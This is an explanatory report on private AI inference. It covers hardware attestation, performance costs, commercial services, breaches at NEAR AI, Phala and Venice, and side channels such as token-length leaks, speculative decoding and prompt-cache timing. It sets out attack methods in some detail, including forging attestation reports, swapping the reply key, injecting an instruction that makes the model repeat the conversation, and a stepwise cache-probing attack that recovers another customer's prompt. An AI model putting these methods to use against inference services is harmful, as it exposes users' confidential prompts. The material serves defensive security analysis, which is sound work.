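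A careful client first sends a fresh random number, which the hardware must include in its signed report. Otherwise, a host could save a valid report, replace the machine's software and keep showing customers the old report. OpenPcc relaxes this rule to save time. Intel's service supplies the random number instead of the client, and the host's gateway can reuse a token until it expires after five minutes, so a host could replay an old report for a few minutes.

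The client then traces the report's signatures back to the hardware maker. NVIDIA, for example, burns a private key into each card at the factory and issues certificates that identify the card. Without this check, a host could forge a report on any computer. The client also checks whether the maker has revoked a certificate, since anyone who extracts a chip's key could sign false reports with it. *Is private inference real yet?*, a public registry that tests providers every day, noted in May 2026 that Phala's checking software read Intel's and NVIDIA's tokens without verifying their signatures. The registry relied on the same software, so its own passing results had the same weakness.

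The graphics card needs a separate check because a genuine processor enclave could send the letter to a card whose protected mode is off, where the host could read it. OpenPcc's client confirms the card's type and checks that it started securely, that its debugging interface is off, and that its firmware matches the expected measurements.

Both reports must also come from the machine that will process the prompt. If the client accepted them separately, a host could combine a genuine processor report with a report from a protected card in another machine. In OpenPcc, software inside the enclave collects both reports before Intel signs the token. The client must therefore trust that software to report the card it actually uses.

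The encryption key must belong to the same enclave. OpenPcc sets up a shared key using a version of the Diffie–Hellman method. In a toy version, each calculation keeps only the remainder after division by 23. The enclave chooses the secret number 6 and publishes the remainder of 5⁶, which is 8. The client chooses the secret number 15 and sends the remainder of 5¹⁵, which is 19. The client calculates 8¹⁵ and the enclave calculates 19⁶. Both get 2, which becomes their shared key. With the far larger numbers used in practice, an eavesdropper who sees both public numbers can't feasibly work out the key.

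Suppose the host replaces the enclave's 8 with 10, which it made from its own secret number, 3. The client calculates 10¹⁵ and gets 5, while the host calculates 19³ and also gets 5. The host can now read the letter and encrypt it again for the enclave, so the customer still gets a normal answer. OpenPcc prevents this by including the following value in the signed token, where ‖ means joining two pieces of data:

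SHA-512(random number ‖ enclave's public key)

The SHA-512 function turns any data into a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. The client calculates the fingerprint of the public key it received and stops if the result doesn't match the token.

Even a genuine enclave could run a program that logs every prompt, so the client also checks a fingerprint of the code. The fingerprint is useful only if people can match it to source code they have inspected. With a reproducible build, anyone can compile the published source and get exactly the same program. A public log of approved fingerprints makes it harder for the host to secretly give one customer a different version. The client must also reject old versions with known flaws, or the host could load one and break into it.

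OpenPcc's prototype is weak here. It has neither a reproducible build nor a public log. The only processor-side code fingerprint in its published list of checks covers the virtual machine's firmware, not the operating system or inference software. The client also accepts processors that Intel reports as "OutOfDate", which may have known security flaws. A law firm should require stricter settings.

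Debug modes must be off because they let an operator inspect a running enclave. Remote login can be just as dangerous. In May 2026, the registry found that Phala models offered through the RedPill service used a development system that let the operator log in.

The client should also check a fingerprint of the model's weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend enclave software that can load different models, so the code fingerprint may stay the same when a host loads a cheaper model. OpenPcc's published checks don't include the weights.

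The client should encrypt the letter only after all these checks pass. If it sends the letter first, it may discover that it has already given the text to the wrong machine. In OpenPcc's design, the enclave deletes the decrypted prompt, its key-value cache entries and any keys made for that request before it returns the answer.

### What OpenPcc costs to run

*OpenPcc* measured the cost with Llama-3 8B on one H100. Its comparison system used the same gateway and inference software with the protection turned off. Getting a new attestation token took about two seconds, while the client's own checks took 1.5 milliseconds. If N requests share a token, the average cost per request in milliseconds is

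2,032 / N + 1.5

A firm that sends one letter waits the full two seconds for attestation. At the measured speed, a busy service could handle just over 200 answers of 128 tokens before a five-minute attestation token expired, which would reduce the average attestation delay to about 11 milliseconds per answer.

The researchers tested 16 combinations of prompt length and number of simultaneous requests. The protected system took a median of 6.7% longer to produce the first token, and 28.9% longer in the worst case, a single 32-token prompt. Later tokens were a median of 3.8% slower. At 88 tokens per second, a 500-token answer takes less than six seconds on one card, while Bel-0's encrypted inference takes minutes.

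*OpenPcc* rates its design as fully achieving seven properties, including reproducible builds and user anonymity, but the prototype doesn't yet have either of those two. The gateway can see the customer's network address because the planned relay doesn't exist. The prototype also runs on only one graphics card and leaves protection against side channels to the hardware makers.

### Apple's system and Anthropic's design

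Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests from Apple Intelligence, the AI features on Apple's devices. It uses a similar sequence of attestation and encryption, but on Apple's own chips. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* notes that Google and Meta also run private AI systems in production.

| | OpenPcc | Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design |
|---|---|---|---|
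| Status | Research prototype | In use by consumers | Design paper |
| Hardware | Intel processor and NVIDIA card | Apple's chips | Several possible types |
| Who vouches for the hardware | Intel and NVIDIA | Apple | The chip maker or cloud provider |
| What outsiders can inspect | Prototype source code | Published software images, but only part of the source and build process | Code shared with the parties or published, preferably with reproducible builds |

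Apple's public log lets researchers inspect the software that its servers are meant to run, which is an advantage over a privacy policy. But Apple also makes and certifies the chips in those servers, so a customer has no independent company to confirm that the hardware reports are genuine. OpenPcc separates these roles, so a dishonest host would need to defeat Intel's or NVIDIA's protection to forge a report, but the customer then depends on both companies.

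Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design protects the model's weights as well as the customer's prompt. The model's owner encrypts the weights and stores the key in a separate system, which releases it only to an enclave whose attestation report it accepts. The owner can therefore rent another company's machines without revealing the weights to that company. The encrypted-inference systems described earlier don't offer that protection.

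The paper also explains that using an enclave doesn't necessarily keep prompts private. The provider's front-end server can decrypt a request and pass the plaintext to the enclave, which still protects the weights. A customer therefore needs to know where requests are decrypted as well as where the model runs. The design also supports cards without a protected mode by restricting access to the enclave, but the authors warn that this isn't "airtight" because data travels to the card unencrypted.

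### Why some workloads slow down much more

A model in an enclave does ordinary arithmetic on plaintext, so the main extra work is encrypting data and commands sent to and from the card. Several measurements show how much the overhead varies with the workload. The last two rows are results that *GPU Confidential Computing* reports from other studies.

| Measurement | Workload | Effect of protection |
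|---|---|---|
| *OpenPcc* | 8-billion-parameter model | First token 6.7% slower at the median |
| Biderman and colleagues | 3-billion-parameter model, 4 to 16 requests at once | About 28.5% slower |
| Biderman and colleagues | 8-billion-parameter model, 4 to 16 requests at once | About 4.6% slower |
| Biderman and colleagues | 32-billion-parameter model, averaged across batch sizes | 0.3% fewer requests per second |
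| 2024 inference benchmark | Language models on an H100 | Below 7% for most requests |
| 2025 training study | Training across protected cards | 8 times longer on average, up to 41.6 times |

*GPU Confidential Computing* compares the speed of the encrypted connection, which NVIDIA measured at roughly 4 GB per second, with the speed of an H100, which can do about 990 trillion operations per second. Dividing the second by the first gives 247,500 operations per byte. The encrypted connection barely limits a task that needs far more operations than that for every byte it moves.

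An 8-billion-parameter model needs about 16 trillion operations to process a 1,000-token prompt. The prompt takes only about 4 KB as token numbers, so the model does four billion operations per byte. The weights are already in the card's memory, so they don't need to cross the connection again. Most of the remaining delay comes from encrypting commands, which takes a smaller share of the time when a large model or long prompt gives the card more to compute.

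Training across several cards moves much more data. For a model with a billion parameters, each card may need to exchange 2 GB of updates after every step. With a common method for four cards, each card sends about 3 GB, which takes 0.75 seconds at 4 GB per second. If the calculation takes 0.1 seconds, the whole step takes about 8.5 times as long as the calculation alone.

Inference can have the same problem when a model is too large for one card. If a host split every layer of Llama-3 70B between two cards, each card would send about 21 GB of intermediate results for an 8,000-token prompt, which would take more than five seconds over the slow encrypted path. Such systems need a faster protected connection between cards. *OpenPcc* points to NVIDIA technology that can attest a group of cards and the switches connecting them, but leaves its use for future work.

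The effect of handling many requests at once is less clear. Biderman and colleagues found that the slowdown grew significantly at 32 or more requests, but the delay OpenPcc added to the first token fell below 1% in some of its largest tests, so a host should test its own mix of requests.

### Private inference on offer

OpenAI began testing Private Inference with a small group of business customers on 25 November 2026. The service processes prompts in attested hardware that customers can independently verify, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (2026). OpenAI has not set a general release date, and 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026) adds that the company has not announced a price. Neither report explains which checks a customer can run or whether OpenAI publishes the enclave's code.

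A companion system, Private Safety Processing, automatically checks for misuse. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention*, OpenAI sees only the category and severity of an alert unless the customer chooses to share the content. The safety software still has to read the prompt, so a customer needs assurance about its code as well as the model's.

Anthropic has announced a different arrangement, in which customers keep stored data in their own cloud accounts under their own keys. This gives them control over retained copies, but doesn't by itself hide a prompt while the model is processing it.

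Cohere, a Canadian AI company, added protected hardware to its Model Vault service in September 2026 at no extra charge. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that every answer comes with an attestation report on the hardware, software and security policies. Intel can check the system against configurations that Cohere has registered. Until Cohere publishes the full serving software, as it plans to, a matching fingerprint shows that the approved version is running but not what it does with prompts. Kerner also found it unclear whether verification happens at start-up or for every request. A report that arrives with the answer comes too late to protect the prompt, so the gateway needs to check a report before sending the prompt.

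Specialised providers already expose more of the evidence. The registry's results from May 2026 show large differences between them:

| Provider | What the registry could check | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| NEAR AI | Random number, processor, key, card and code fingerprint on four models | Its gateway accepted any up-to-date Intel enclave, whatever code it ran |
| Phala, through RedPill | The same items on two models | The operator could log in |
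| Chutes, through RedPill | Random number, processor and key on two models | No card report or code fingerprint |
| Venice | All required items on one model | No usable report for three others |
| Tinfoil | A separate audit found the operator's settings could not affect the prompt's path | The automated test got no usable reports |

According to the registry, a strict client could close NEAR AI's gap by accepting only specified code fingerprints. Customers may have to set this up themselves. Phala's *Private Inference* says its client confirms the software version when the customer supplies a list of accepted fingerprints. Without that list, the client can confirm that it has reached a genuine enclave, but not that the enclave runs code the customer approved.

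Someone also has to inspect the approved code. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, found only one professional audit of the software behind NEAR AI, Phala and Venice's encrypted service. That 2025 audit covered dstack, a shared component. Volunteers do most of the other checking, using the public code and attestation reports.

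## How attested inference has failed in practice

A client that checks an enclave's report before sending a prompt still relies on four assumptions. The chip must keep its signing key secret, the approved software must have no exploitable flaw, the host must leave the protection switched on, and the encryption must tie the client's messages to the enclave it checked. Each assumption has failed at least once since September 2025, in a live service or in a researcher's demonstration. In most of these cases, the client's checks would still have passed.

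### Forged reports from genuine chips

In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that lets someone with physical access to a server forge the reports that Intel processors sign. The attacker puts a small device between a memory chip and its slot on the motherboard to record the encrypted data passing between them. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, says the equipment costs under $1,000 and the attack takes about 15 minutes. WireTap, a similar attack from the month before, took less than 45 minutes on servers with an older type of memory. The attacker also needs control of the operating system, as the cryptographer Schneier notes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025).

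The weakness is that these processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. If a program writes 5, then 8, then 5 again to one address, the device might record K7, Q2 and K7. The attacker can't read the numbers directly, but can tell that the first and third are equal. Chip makers accepted this for the sake of speed, according to a passage quoted in the comments on Schneier's post. Early enclaves protected at most 256 MB and could encrypt every write differently, but doing the same for terabytes of server memory would slow the machine badly.

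Repeated ciphertexts can expose a signing key. For each signature, the attestation software picks a fresh secret number, k. The public parts of the signature, r and s, satisfy

s × k = h + r × d (mod n)

Here h is a fingerprint of the signed report, d is the secret key and n is a known constant. Suppose n = 23, r = 2, s = 6 and h = 4. An attacker who works out from the memory traffic that k was 3 can calculate 6 × 3 = 18. Subtracting h gives 2 × d = 14, so the key is 7.

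The researchers used a real key to sign a report containing meaningless code fingerprints, and it passed Intel's verification at the highest trust level, "UpToDate". An attacker would instead insert the fingerprints the client expects.

The graphics card's report gave no extra protection, because nothing bound it to one virtual machine. The researchers took a genuine report from an NVIDIA card in another computer and presented it as their own. They could then run a language-model application outside any enclave and still pass its attestation checks. If the law firm had sent Daniel Marsh's letter to such a machine, the firm's gateway would have found valid signatures from Intel and NVIDIA, and the host could have read the letter.

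### Physical attacks and the location of the server

Intel and AMD both consider attacks on the memory connection out of scope for their enclaves. Intel can't repair the memory encryption with a microcode update, and AMD plans no firmware update, so the weakness will last as long as the affected chips stay in use. Programmers can reduce the risk by storing a changing counter beside each piece of secret data, so that equal values no longer look equal when encrypted. A 64-bit counter for every 64 bits of data doubles the memory that data takes up.

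Schneier objects that enclaves are supposed to protect data from people with physical access. He is right when the host is hostile, because the host owns the servers, employs the people who can open them and controls the software underneath the enclave.

The Ritual employee's post is more favourable to large cloud companies. Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of physical access control, so an outsider would struggle to fit a device to a running server unnoticed. The post also quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on this technology at Google, as saying that management would hesitate because a single whistleblower could destroy a business worth billions. That is a sensible reason to trust a large host with a legal letter, but it doesn't protect a customer whose prompt goes to a server in an unknown seller's home.

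The hardware report alone doesn't show that a protected virtual machine is running in Google's data centre. Google publishes the firmware for these machines, and according to one post, anyone could run it in a basement and get a report just like one from the data centre.

Two schemes are meant to fill this gap. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement lets a server's operator sign a statement that it controls a particular chip. If the operator resets the chip after a suspected theft, the chip gets a new identity, and reports forged under the old one no longer match. When the post appeared, Intel had published the specification but not the tools, and AMD had announced nothing similar. In the other scheme, Proof of Cloud, human witnesses confirm that a given machine is under a given provider's control. Phala promoted it in response to TEE.fail, while telling its users they didn't need to take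 any action. Microsoft's Azure already signs such statements for its enclaves. Amazon does the same for Nitro, its own isolation system, which does not encrypt memory.

For now, customers largely have to trust Google, Microsoft or Amazon. A signed statement of a machine's location rules out machines run by unknown parties, but the customer then has to trust the company that signed it, which is what the enclave was meant to avoid.

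A government might also order a chip maker to hand over its keys in secret, though the post calls this speculative. Bednar (2026), in *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, argues that Intel would never help a small provider forge reports, because discovery would ruin its reputation. This argument is convincing about voluntary help, but less so about help required by a legal order.

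### The NEAR AI breach

On 8 November 2026, an attacker who had broken into one of NEAR AI's inference servers could see customers' requests as the server processed them. According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), these included requests in confidential mode, which run inside an enclave. The flaw was in SGLang, the open-source program that serves the model inside the enclave, rather than in the chips.

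According to Miller, the attacker used an SGLang function that updates a model's weights and can run incoming data as code. Operators are meant to protect it with an administrator's password, but NEAR AI had never set one. Only NEAR AI's proxy, a program that handles requests before SGLang does, kept outsiders away from the function, and a bug in the proxy let the attacker through.

From that server, the attacker reached systems outside the enclave and downloaded account details for about 100 users. The attacker also took chat histories, settings and logs from 18 AI agents on an older system that had never run in an enclave. Two customers' access keys were exposed in logs.

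A client could not have detected the break-in from the attestation report, because the report identifies the software that started, and that software was the approved version, which contained the flaw. The missing password was visible in NEAR AI's public configuration files, though. The company teemoon, which makes an Android app for NEAR AI, had been publishing reviews of every NEAR AI software image since July. In August it noted that SGLang's control functions needed no password, and in September that only the proxy protected them. It missed that one of those functions could run code and that the proxy had a security flaw.

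NEAR AI fixed the flaw on all its servers, replaced its credentials and told users it had not contacted that they needed to do nothing. But The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026) notes that the company has not said whether it contacted the people whose requests passed through the server. The Brave browser's assistant, Leo, sends some of its chats to a NEAR AI enclave, and the company has not said whether the affected server handled any of them.

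### The bypassed enclave at Phala

Phala's protection was not fully on when it was attacked. The attacker broke into the company's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the enclave, and reached a server running in a developer bypass mode. Such modes let developers test software without the normal restrictions, so a server running in one should never handle a customer's prompt. Miller concludes that the enclave should have stopped the attack if Phala had used it properly. Kang likewise notes that the hardware worked as designed even though the attacker could read requests.

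A client that insisted on a report from a fully protected server should have refused to send anything to this one. But most of Phala's traffic came through OpenRouter, which sent it between 40 and 75 billion tokens a day in the month before the traffic stopped on 11 November. Customers who come through a router normally encrypt only to the router and never check the enclave themselves, so Phala's protected hardware gave them little more assurance than a privacy policy. Miller writes that Phala was apparently one of the three providers that OpenRouter removed after the Dragos study.

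Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had already warned Phala that production traffic was passing through software left in a development bypass mode. Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026) describes another breach, in June, in which an attacker exploited a flaw in a control interface to add a start-up script to customers' protected machines. The script may have read passwords and other secrets that those machines decrypted when they started.

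### Settings that the fingerprint leaves out

An enclave can accept dangerous data from the host even with its protection on. Before Meta launched the system that runs AI features on WhatsApp messages, the security company Trail of Bits audited it for such problems. The company's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. WhatsApp's client would have accepted the attestation report despite each of the flaws below.

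| Flaw | What an attacker could do | Meta's fix |
|---|---|---|
| The enclave loaded some settings after the chip had taken the code fingerprint | Add a setting that loads malicious code, for instance to log every message | Allow only safe characters and reject known dangerous settings |
| The fingerprint left out the tables that describe the hardware to the operating system | Invent a device that can read the enclave's memory | Verify the tables' signatures at start-up |
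| The client believed the firmware's own statement of its security updates | Run old firmware with known flaws and claim that it was current | Read the update level from AMD's signed certificate |
| The report contained no random number from the client | Steal an enclave's keys once, then impersonate it indefinitely | Include a random number from each connection |

Engineers disagree about how much the last flaw matters. Phala uses a similar design in dstack, the software its enclaves run on, and calls it a trade-off. Phala argues that an attacker would first have to extract a key from a running enclave, and that the right response would be to stop accepting that enclave's code fingerprint. Trail of Bits replies, in effect, that breaking in once is much easier than keeping access, and that without a fresh random number, one break-in becomes permanent. Trail of Bits has the better argument,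 because Phala's remedy works only after someone notices the theft. NEAR AI's breach also shows that attackers do get inside enclaves.

Some clients skip basic checks. Cure53 (2026), another security company, found that ExpressVPN's AI service did not verify the signatures on attestation reports. Another flaw let an attacker alter the enclave's configuration. Customers who rely on the provider's app can't easily notice a missing signature check, which is a good reason for a firm to run its own gateway.

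### The answer key in Venice's encryption

Venice resells access to models that run in other companies' enclaves and offers end-to-end encryption for some of them. The client encrypts the prompt with the enclave's public key and includes its own public key, which the enclave uses to encrypt the answer. According to Venice's documentation, the client sends its key in the request headers, outside the encrypted message.

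A security researcher known as KTibow reported the consequence on 25 November 2026. Miller explains that Venice's server rewrites that header on every request, so an insider or an intruder at Venice could insert their own key. The enclave would then encrypt the answer with the attacker's key, and the attacker could read it, re-encrypt it with the customer's key and pass it on. The customer would see a normal answer and a valid attestation report.

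The answer alone would reveal most of what the law firm needs to protect, since the draft reply names Daniel Marsh, his bank and the sum he owes. KTibow also warned that Venice or Phala could add an instruction telling the model to repeat everything said so far, because the enclave's key is public and anyone can encrypt an extra message to it. The protocol can prevent both attacks by putting the key used to encrypt the answer inside the client's encrypted message and making the enclave reject any message the client didn't write.

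Volunteers had reviewed the same code four times since March and missed this flaw. One review was Miller's own, and two were by Bednar, who wrote a program that encrypts prompts for Venice on the customer's machine. Bednar's August audit did find other problems. He traced the prompt to a gateway enclave run by Phala, which decrypts it and forwards it to a second enclave. He found that the gateway used a development version of dstack and built its code at start-up instead of loading a fixed program. Someone could have added a key for remote login, and the attestation report would not show whether anyone had. The gateway also checked the next machine and recorded the result, but did not always stop if the check failed.

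A different protocol flaw affects attested TLS, which combines an attestation report with the encryption used for secure websites. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. An attacker can redirect a connection so that the client verifies a genuine server but encrypts its data to a compromised one. The protocol checks which software is running but not which server the client has reached, so a client that follows it correctly can't notice the switch. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The flaw affected WhatsApp's system and Contrast, a product from the German company Edgeless Systems.

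### An audit of six systems

The failures described so far mostly expose data, but attestation can also pass when the host runs the wrong calculation. In *Attested Code, Unattested Behavior*, Kang and his team audited six enclave-based inference systems and found nine recurring classes of failure. In one class, verification passed for a model the customer had not approved. In another, nobody checked generation settings, such as those that control how the software picks the next token. In a third, there was no evidence that the processor and graphics card had taken part in the same inference. TEE.fail exploited this gap with its borrowed report.

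A client can detect the wrong model by checking a fingerprint of the weights. If the attestation report leaves out the weights or the settings, the client can't check them, so the firm has to find out what a provider's report covers before choosing one.

### Outside audits, public logs and smaller programs

Professional audits find such flaws when a company commissions them early and acts on the results. Meta fully fixed 16 of the 28 WhatsApp issues and partly fixed four before launch. It explained why it left the other eight, all minor, unfixed. Trail of Bits thinks tests with malicious inputs would have caught many of the issues sooner.

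Most of the smaller providers have had much less scrutiny. zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* (2025) took two consultants less than three weeks and covered parts of two code bases at fixed versions. The SGLang flaw was in a different program. Miller knows of no private-inference provider with a bug bounty that pays outsiders for reporting flaws in this software. Phala has since fixed several faults in dstack's attestation checks, but it still listed a start-up check that the graphics card is in protected mode as a planned improvement.

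Apple's devices automatically check its public log of Private Cloud Compute software and, according to the blog Unmitigated Risk, refuse to connect to a server whose measurements don't match an entry. Reviewers can also use the log after a breach to see what was running on a given day. The log does not establish whether the code is safe, as teemoon's reviews of NEAR AI's published software showed.

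Removing code can be more effective than reviewing it. A service that only answers prompts doesn't need a function that replaces the model's weights at runtime. If NEAR AI had built its enclave image without that function, the attacker could not have used it, whatever the state of the proxy or the password. However, hosts choose programs like SGLang for their speed and wide range of features, and they would have to maintain a stripped-down version separately.

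### Proving what the software can do with a prompt

Audits and tests examine only some of the ways a program can behave. Formal verification uses a mathematical proof to show that a program has a stated property in every case the proof's model covers. Kang describes two systems, both part of a project called Confine, that apply formal verification to zero data retention.

Verity is an inference service that Kang's team designed for verification. It runs Qwen3-0.6B, a model with about 600 million parameters. Its proofs establish that a successful answer depends only on the current request and the approved model, and that it returns through the requesting client's encrypted channel. They also cover how the service reuses private memory, because a program can read another customer's old key-value cache entry without any ordinary memory error.

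Bastion proves a narrower property of an existing program, llama2.c, without changing it. The compiled program can't create, modify or delete files, and it can write output only to one private channel to another program. The proof holds for any weights in the Llama-2-7B format, so a provider could retrain the model without repeating the proof. But it doesn't show that the answers are correct, and the program at the other end of the channel also has to be trustworthy.

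Proofs like these address the weakness that NEAR AI's attacker exploited. A program that lets outsiders run their own code could not satisfy Bastion's property, since that code could write anywhere. The proofs hold only if the processor protects the enclave and the host has switched the protection on, so they would not have stopped TEE.fail or the attack on Phala.

The models and software they cover are also much smaller and simpler than what commercial hosts run. Verity's model is less than a tenth the size of the 8-billion-parameter models in the encrypted-inference tests, and llama2.c is a short teaching program that runs on an ordinary processor. SGLang is much larger, changes often and depends on graphics-card software, some of it proprietary. A law firm could use a verified service today for a simple job such as sorting letters by topic, but it could also run a model that small on its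 own laptop.

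## What leaks when the text itself is protected

An enclave or encrypted computation can hide every word of Daniel Marsh's letter but still reveal when the firm sent it, how long the answer was and how fast it arrived. These indirect sources of information are called side channels, and what they reveal depends on who is observing them.

| Observer | What it can measure |
|---|---|
| Someone on the network, such as an internet provider or the operator of a Wi-Fi hotspot | Network addresses, and the size, direction and timing of each packet |
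| Another customer of the same host | How fast the host answers that customer's own requests, and how many of their tokens came from a cache |
| The host, watching an enclave from outside | Everything a network observer sees, plus the enclave's pattern of memory use |
| The host, running an encrypted computation | When each request arrives, and the number and size of the ciphertexts |

The host of an enclave is on the network path, so it can run any of the network attacks below, with less interference from other traffic.

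### How a streamed answer reveals its topic

When a service streams an answer token by token, transport encryption hides the text but reveals the length of each token, because an encrypted message is as long as the original plus a fixed number of bytes. If that fixed number is 100, packets of 104, 107 and 105 bytes carry tokens of 4, 7 and 5 characters. Those lengths match "Your client owes", counting each space as part of the token that follows it. They also match many other phrases, but the longer the sequence of lengths, the fewer sensible sentences match it.

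In 2024 Weiss and colleagues trained a language model to reconstruct text from such sequences of lengths. *From Models to Services* (2026) reports that the model reconstructed 29% of responses and inferred the topic of 55%, while *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) gives 27% and 53%. The attack requires each packet to carry a single token.

An observer who wants only the topic can train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to recognise it from packet sizes and the time between packets. The observer collects the examples by asking the same service many questions about one subject and many about others. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested this at Microsoft on 28 models. They sent 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, each 100 times, along with 11,716 unrelated questions from the website Quora. They kept 20 of the 100 versions for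 testing, so the classifier couldn't succeed by memorising questions. On a score where 100% is perfect and guessing gets about 50%, the best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the models. Amazon's Nova Lite leaked least, at 71%.

A real observer would have to find rare conversations among many others. McDonald and Bar Or project that with 10,000 other conversations for each one about money laundering, an observer could find 5% to 20% of the targets on 17 models with no false alarms. Their test is too small to support this projection. Even if a classifier raised no false alarms on the 11,716 other questions, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as one in 3,900 (at 95% confidence). That would mean 2.6 false alarms for every target conversation, and the observer would catch at most a fifth of the targets. The attack is more convincing as a way to choose whom to watch more closely, especially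 if the same person keeps returning to the subject.

*NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that tries to recover whole conversations. The attacker uses the same application as the victim and stores its own conversations with the traffic they produced. It then finds the stored examples closest to the victim's traffic, has a language model write a conversation that fits the recorded sizes, and refines the guess. On medical and legal material, the attack recovered about 70% of the information on average, even though the services had some defences. The paper counts a reconstruction as successful at 50% similarity in meaning, so the output can be closer to a rough summary than a transcript, though even a rough summary may be damaging enough for a law firm.

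Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 encrypted exchanges with ten small open models. Their classifier used only the answer traffic to identify which of six kinds of request had been made, such as summarising or writing code, and was right 67% of the time, against 17% for guessing. It also identified the model with 97.7% accuracy. When teams of AI agents worked on one of ten tasks, including contract analysis, a classifier identified the task about 85% of the time, and 67% to 78% of the time with only one agent's traffic. The classifiers always chose from a fixed list they had been trained on, so the task would be harder for an observer who doesn't know what to expect.

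### Speculative decoding

Many hosts speed up their models with speculative decoding. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, keeping the draft up to the first token it rejects. Predictable phrases therefore arrive several tokens at a time, while names and unusual words tend to arrive one token at a time. Packet sizes vary with the number of tokens that arrive together, so they leak information about the text.

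In *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) recorded the pattern in which tokens arrived in answers to 50 medical questions, then tried to recognise new answers to the same questions. On a server more than 1,500 miles away, they identified the right question 78% of the time when the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens, was low. At the highest temperature they tried, accuracy fell to 24%, compared with 2% for guessing. Three other forms of speculative decoding, tested locally, gave 92% to 100% accuracy at the low temperature. When the attacker didn't know the exact wording of the questions, accuracy was only 20% to 40%. Padding every token to the same length doesn't stop the attack, because the number of tokens in a packet still varies.

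One of these schemes, REST, copies its drafts from a store of earlier text, which exposes that store to other customers. Any run of tokens that arrives together must be in the store, so a customer can collect such runs by requesting a lot of text. Wei and colleagues extracted about 200,000 distinct sequences in three hours from a store of 120,000 conversations. A host using REST should fill the store only with public text.

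A customer can also run the small model locally. In one such design, the local model reads the private text and drafts the answer, and the host's model checks the draft without seeing that text. *Answer-Only Disclosure* (2026) tested this design with a secret six-digit code in the private text. The code never appeared in the final answer, but in 5 of 48 sessions rejected drafts revealed all six digits to the host. The paper proposes reversing the roles, so that the host drafts and the local model accepts or replaces each token. The host then learns only the answer.

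### How one customer can test another's prompt

Each token's entry in the key-value cache depends only on that token and the ones before it, so a host can reuse one customer's entries for another customer's prompt up to the point where the two prompts differ. The second customer then gets the first token of the answer sooner, and can tell from the shorter wait that somebody recently sent a prompt with the same opening.

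Suppose the law firm uses a drafting program that anyone can buy. Its prompts begin with a long standard instruction, followed by "The client's bank is". An attacker who has the same program could proceed like this:

1. The firm sends its prompt, and the host caches it.
2. The attacker sends the instruction with a random ending, asks for a one-token answer and times it. This is the wait for an ending that nobody has sent.
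3. The attacker tries the endings "Eastvale", "Westbrook" and "Northmoor".
4. "Northmoor" comes back faster, so another customer has sent it recently.
5. The attacker adds "Northmoor" to the known opening and starts guessing the next words.

The host also caches each guess, so a wrong guess can look right when the attacker repeats it. Hosts cache text in blocks, which are 16 tokens long in vLLM, a widely used serving program, so the attacker may have to guess several words at once.

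The attack works well in the laboratory. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Asked*, used the order of the answers instead of response times, because the server they attacked prioritized the request with the longest cached match. They recovered prompts fully or partly in 99% of cases when they knew the template and 95% when they knew nothing. With a known template, 60 requests were enough to find a user's gender, age, weight and height. Distance gives little protection, since Ibrahim and colleagues perfectly separated cached from uncached openings on a llama.cpp server over an internet connection with an average round trip of 78 milliseconds.

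Commercial hosts also used to be exposed to this. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li et al., 2025) found caching at 8 of 17 providers in autumn 2024, and 7 of those 8 shared a cache among all their customers. At least five providers made changes after the researchers contacted them, and large services now generally limit each cache to one account or organisation.

### Routers that merge their customers

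A router can undo that separation by sending many customers' requests through a single account at the provider, which then treats them all as one customer. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai et al., 2026) tested five open-source routers with OpenAI and Anthropic. None gave each customer a separate provider account by default, and on all five, one customer could detect another's prompt when they shared an account. The attacker didn't need to time responses, because the providers report how many input tokens came from the cache.

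On OpenRouter, the researchers found leaks between accounts for 12 of 28 popular closed models. Those 12 carried about a third of the group's traffic. Most of the other tests were inconclusive. On one route, the researchers compared using OpenRouter's own provider account with having each customer supply a separate provider key. The leak appeared in all five trials with OpenRouter's account and in none with separate keys. A firm that wants to keep its router can therefore supply its own provider key.

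Sun and colleagues planted a prompt on one commercial route and recovered eight consecutive words from it, choosing each word from four candidates. Because they guessed one word at a time, they had to test 32 candidates instead of 65,536 combinations. Recovering a real name would take far more guesses, and the text would have to stay in the cache until the attacker finished.

### Why hiding the time saved is not enough

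Some designs keep a shared cache but disguise its effect. *Mirage* (2026) holds back the first token until about 97% of uncached requests would have received theirs. This makes a cached prompt look uncached, but customers lose the faster first token that a cache gives them.

Disguising only the cached request still leaks information, because when a server skips some work, every request waiting behind it starts sooner (Sun and Xiao, 2026, *Where the Savings Go*). On an idle server, a cached opening of 1,024 tokens let all 16 requests in the queue finish 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier. An attacker can surround a guess with small requests and time those instead. In a replay of real traffic at up to half the server's capacity, a single guess was enough for texts of 256 tokens or more. The attacker said "cached" at least 98 percentage points more often when the text was cached than when it wasn't.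 To cut that gap to 10 points on an idle server, the host had to add random delays averaging between 0.15 and 4.9 seconds per response. Sun and Xiao also prove that any benefit a customer can notice from other customers' text must leak something about that text.

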